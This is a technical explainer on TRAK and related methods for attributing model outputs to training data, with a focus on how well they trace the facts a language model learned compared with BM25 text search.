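The library still works as a compact reference implementation, with fewer than 1,000 lines of code, but its development has slowed considerably. In late November 2026, the newest version on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, was 0.3.2. According to RepositoryStats' *MadryLab / trak*, that version was released on January 17, 2024, and the repository had seven open issues and 46 closed ones in March 2025. The documentation still includes a warning that TRAK is under active development and many things may change.

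New users can install the package as `traker`. The basic version needs only PyTorch, while the fast version includes the GPU projection and requires compatible versions of a C compiler and Nvidia's CUDA toolkit. Compatibility is likely to be the main difficulty. In the 2024 instructions for dattri, which uses the same projection code (fast_jl), Deng and colleagues advise using a PyTorch version below 2.3 because of known problems with that code. They list Python 3.10, PyTorch 2.1.0 and CUDA 11.8 as a working combination.

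Mengzhou Xia, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues used TRAK's projection code in *LESS* (2024) to compress gradients when choosing data for fine-tuning language models. They found that training on a selected 5% of the data often gave better results than training on all of it. Logan Engstrom, Axel Feldmann and Mądry used TRAK itself in *DsDm* (2024) to estimate which training text would most improve a language model on chosen tasks. Both projects used attribution to build a better training set, whereas the CLIP experiment used it to explain a finished model.

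The dattri tool is better for comparing attribution methods. It implements TRAK alongside TracIn, several versions of influence functions and other methods, and users can switch between them without rewriting their training code. It also measures the LDS and includes benchmarks for images, text and music. Those 2024 benchmarks used small models, with at most 13.3 million parameters, so they are little help in choosing a method for a large model.

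Other libraries focus on scale or on a particular method. Kronfluence computes influence functions with the EK-FAC approximation. Sang Keun Choe and colleagues released LogIX with *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) and used it on language models with billions of parameters. It reduces the computation needed for projection by working on each layer's inputs and output gradients separately, without first building the full gradient. For repeating the CLIP experiment, trak is still the better starting point because it already includes the output function.

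### Extending TRAK to diffusion models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it over many small steps. Georgiev, Joshua Vendrow, Hadi Salman, Park and Mądry adapted TRAK to these models in *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023). They attribute individual steps instead of only the finished image, because different features of the image form at different steps. For example, an early step may determine what the image shows, and a later one may determine a detail such as color. The output function is based on the model's training loss, which is the error in its prediction of the noise.

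Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues challenged this choice in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2024). They computed gradients of other functions instead of the loss, including the squared size of the predicted noise, which doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. This gave a much higher LDS and larger effects in removal tests, although there is no theoretical reason why it should work better. They found this in small image models and in a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

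Their result casts doubt on the reasoning behind TRAK's output functions as well as on the diffusion version. Park and colleagues derived the functions for classifiers and CLIP from the form of the training loss. The removal test shows that the CLIP function, a sum of log-odds, works well, but not that it is the best choice, because they compared TRAK with other attribution methods and not with other output functions for CLIP. A user who defines a function for a new task should therefore try several and compare them by retraining.

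## Can TRAK find where a language model learned a fact?

A language model that completes "Paris is the capital of ___" with "France" learned the answer somewhere in its training text. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced FTRACE-TREx, a benchmark that measures how well attribution methods find the passages from which a model learned a fact, a task they called fact tracing. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on this benchmark, and TRAK did worse than an ordinary text search that doesn't use the model.

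### How FTRACE-TREx works

The training data are sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, annotated with the facts they express. A fact links a subject to an object, as "capital of" links Paris to France. Akyürek and colleagues made 1,560,453 training passages by hiding either the subject or the object in each sentence, and trained the model to fill it in. The 31,479 queries are short sentences written from templates, and each tests a single fact. A training passage that expresses the same fact as the query is called a proponent.

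The model, Google's mT5, was pretrained on all of Wikipedia, so it could already answer some of the questions. The benchmark therefore counts only "novel facts", which the model gets wrong before fine-tuning on the passages and answers correctly afterwards. The idea is that it must have learned these facts during fine-tuning.

Each method ranks a query's proponents among 300 distractors, because scoring every passage for every query would have taken too much computation. The distractors are the 100 passages that best match the query's wording, 100 with the same answer and 100 random ones.

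The measure of success is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked proponent. If the best ranks for three queries are 1, 4 and 2, the MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.58. A perfect score is 1. Only the highest-ranked proponent counts, so a method can score well even if it ranks the others low.

### Text search beats TRAK

The text search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

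To use TRAK, Park and colleagues needed an output function for hidden words. The model predicts a hidden name one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each prediction is a choice among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Park and colleagues added up the log-odds of these choices, as they had for CLIP:

f(z; θ) = Σⱼ log( pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) )

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token j.

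The TRAK authors fine-tuned mt5-small, the 300-million-parameter version of mT5, and computed TRAK scores from 10 models with a projection dimension of 4,000. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn.

TRAK's lead over TracIn is less impressive than it looks, because a well-tuned TracIn might have matched it. Akyürek and colleagues had already raised TracIn's MRR to between 0.49 and 0.62 by rescaling the gradients, giving them all the same length, and choosing the best layers. Their model was larger, with 580 million parameters, so the scores are not directly comparable. But BM25 scored 0.78 in their tests, almost the same as in Park and colleagues' tests, so the task was probably about equally hard.

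### Removing the passages

Park and colleagues then tested whether the model had actually learned the facts from the passages that BM25 found. They chose 50 novel facts and made three reduced training sets. They removed the 500 passages with the highest TRAK scores for each fact from the first set, BM25's top 500 for each fact from the second, and every annotated proponent of the 50 facts from the third. They fine-tuned new models on each set and averaged the results of eight models.

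| Passages removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy | MRR on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34% | 0.42 |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10% | 0.77 |
| Annotated proponents | 10,780 | 12% | (correct by definition) |

The original accuracy on the 50 facts was 100% by construction. Models trained without the examples TRAK chose got about 17 of them wrong, while models trained without the annotated proponents got only about six wrong. This is surprising because removing the annotated proponents should leave no direct statement of any of the facts in the training set.

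Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's low MRR is an artifact of the benchmark and not a flaw in TRAK. They offer three possible reasons why a model could know a fact without its proponents:

- **Annotation errors.** Some passages may state the fact without being labeled as proponents. Park and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference.
- **Combined facts.** A model could learn from one passage that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt, then work out which country has the largest pyramid. Neither passage counts as a proponent.
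- **Sentence patterns.** A passage that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help a model work out that a person from Korea is "Korean".

### How far the removal test supports this

The TRAK and BM25 sets differ by only 232 passages, so their sizes allow a fair comparison. The set of proponents is about 40% smaller than TRAK's, which could partly explain why removing it had a weaker effect. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, though, because removing BM25's much larger set had no greater effect than removing the proponents.

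With only 50 facts, sampling error alone could shift the 34% by as much as 13 percentage points in either direction, but a gap of more than 20 points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper describes no control in which the researchers removed random passages. This matters most for the two smaller effects, 10% and 12%, because some of each could be ordinary variation between training runs. The 50 facts were ones that a fine-tuned model had answered correctly, and a new model trained on the same data might miss a few of them anyway. If so, removing the proponents did even less than it seems, which would strengthen the case against the benchmark's labels.

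The lack of a second control, removing random passages with the same answer as the query, could weaken the case for TRAK. Akyürek and colleagues noticed that attribution methods tend to pick passages with the same answer. Removing hundreds of passages whose answer is "France" could make a model less likely to say "France" to any question, including the one about Paris. That would be a real effect of the training data, but a much less specific one than teaching the model about Paris. The control would show how much of the 34% comes from this general effect.

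The test shows that the annotated proponents are a poor indicator of what the model depends on, but it doesn't establish that TRAK ranks passages well. The model retained two thirds of the facts when the passages TRAK selected were removed from its training data.

### Fact tracing and behavior tracing

Park and colleagues distinguish fact tracing, which is finding a source that supports what a model wrote, from behavior tracing, which is finding the training data that caused the model to write it.

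Readers need fact tracing to check a claim. It doesn't require access to the model, and a good source is useful even if it wasn't in the training data, so BM25 or a web search is a sensible tool. A developer who wants to change a model's output needs behavior tracing, because the model may still be able to produce a fact after the developer deletes every passage that states it.

*Small edits, large models* (2026) studies how Wikipedia advocacy shapes language models' values, using two methods together. A gradient-based method measures how relevant each of 72 documents is to a query, and MAGIC estimates how the model's loss would change without that document. The researchers ran MAGIC with five random seeds for each set of queries because its scores depend on the order in which the model sees the documents.

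### The gap in larger models and in pretraining

The mT5 experiments covered only fine-tuning, but language models learn most of their facts in pretraining. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on C4, a 160-billion-token collection of web text. They also developed TrackStar, which keeps TRAK's random projection and reweighting matrix. Unlike TRAK, it uses gradients of the ordinary loss, scales them to equal length and gives less weight to features that all the queries share, such as the wording of a template.

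Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without selected passages would have taken too much compute. Chang and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this over the top 10 passages for each of 5,415 facts. In the first experiment, each method searched all 19.6 million sentences in a version of the TREx data, with no shortlist of candidates.

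| Source of passages | MRR | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | +0.52% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |

The same split appeared when they searched all 365 million passages of C4. BM25 had a higher MRR than TrackStar (0.687 vs. 0.338), but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more (2.11% vs. 0.83%).

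The effect of one extra training step on a passage is weaker evidence than a removal test. It measures how much the passage changes a finished model, which may be little if the model already learned the fact from that passage. Gradient-based scores are also designed to predict a similar effect, so the test may favor TrackStar over BM25.

TrackStar's passages give some support to Park and colleagues' explanations. For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, almost 40% of its top passages stated the fact, and about another 40% at least partly matched one of the two names. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed Addis Ababa because the name is Ethiopian. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages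 were irrelevant, such as a podcast about bar games for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

The gap narrows as models improve. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training, which suggests that better models rely more on passages that state the fact. But even in the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was large.

Chang and colleagues also traced wrong answers, which is closer to debugging. The model got 1,592 of the queries wrong, and for 28.5% of these TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of the answers were acceptable. For example, the benchmark's answer for Ricky Gervais's job was "comedian", and the model answered "actor".

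### Removal tests after TRAK

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) also used FTRACE, with three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting passages in its top 50, while LESS, the data selection method that uses TRAK's projection code, placed 4% there. But when the researchers removed each method's top 10 passages and retrained the model, it answered fewer questions correctly without LESS's passages (29%) than without BM25's (39%). The order was the same for the two smaller models. The researchers did not test TRAK itself, and this study also lacked a comparison with removing random passages.

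Jiao and colleagues argue that FTRACE favors text search because its queries and supporting passages use similar words. In their own benchmark, they planted false facts in the training data, such as that an Italian cheese comes from Canada, and asked which examples had taught the model to give the false answers. BM25 found 31% of the relevant examples for Llama 3.1 8B, and a method that compares the directions of gradients found 63%. Removing the examples this gradient method ranked highest cut the rate of false answers to 1%, compared with 27% for BM25. However, a method that used the plain dot product of the gradients did worse than BM25 on both measures.

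*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adds random passages as a baseline and traces whole sentences that the model generated, instead of short answers chosen by the researchers. Its gradient-based method outperformed the random baseline, BM25 and a search based on text embeddings, but the retraining experiment on literary text used only five queries.

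In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models need passages that state a fact to learn it. They pretrained a small GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia, then trained another after removing every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact the first model knew. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that name was very common.

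The first model answered correctly on roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that appeared often enough in the data to be learned. The second model got 261 of these wrong, so it still got about 60% right. Some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the test was multiple choice, and the filter may have missed some sentences. Even so, the result agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that a model can often still produce a fact after its obvious sources are removed.

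The results are less encouraging for attribution methods. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of them, including TrackStar but not TRAK, on the facts that the second model had lost. At most 26% of the 10 sentences each method ranked highest mentioned both the subject and the object. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one. Some of those sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, but the researchers also found that the methods favored very short fragments, such as a dateline with a city's name.

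There is less evidence for models above 8 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters by Laura Ruis and colleagues. In that study, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential for only 30–55% of queries.

### Why TRAK fails on larger searches

The benchmark does not fully explain TRAK's results. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK on the original task with 300 distractors, its MRR was 0.401, close to Park and colleagues' 0.42. When TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001, while TrackStar reached 0.365 on the same search. A shortlist hides many errors. If a method wrongly gives high scores to one passage in a thousand, 300 distractors will usually contain none of those passages, but the full collection will contain thousands.

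Chang and colleagues trace much of the failure to the confidence weights in Q. The gradient of a token's loss is 1 − p times the gradient of its log-odds, so each token needs its own weight. TRAK instead gives the whole passage a single weight based on the average probability. This is harmless when the passage has one hidden token, but not when the model predicts every word. If a passage has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, their weights should be 0.01 and 0.5. TRAK gives both about 0.26, so the easy token gets about 25 times the weight it should. Weighting each token separately raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122, and scaling the gradients to equal length helped further.

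In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TRAK on invented facts. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. The model could only have learned that value from the documents about the function, so there was no doubt about which documents were the right ones. When one document described each function, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per function, fewer than 10% of the right documents were in its top 50. Adding irrelevant documents with the same format as the queries reduced its success to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

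Yu and colleagues also repeated the removal test on FTRACE-TREx, with eight retraining runs. Removing the passages selected by standard TRAK reduced accuracy by only 8%, compared with 34% in the original paper, while removing those selected by EK-FAC reduced it by 30%. When they dropped the confidence weights, the reduction for TRAK rose to 40%. For EK-FAC, it rose to 46% when they made the same change and based each passage's score on only its 10 most influential tokens.

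Their explanation is that once a model has learned a fact, it becomes nearly certain of the words that state it. The weight 1 − p is then close to zero, which suppresses the words that matter. This seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that tokens the model is confident about get too much weight. The data may explain the difference. After fine-tuning on a small set of facts, the tokens a model is sure of may include those that state the facts, whereas in ordinary web text they may be mostly grammar and common phrases. Neither team tested this explanation.
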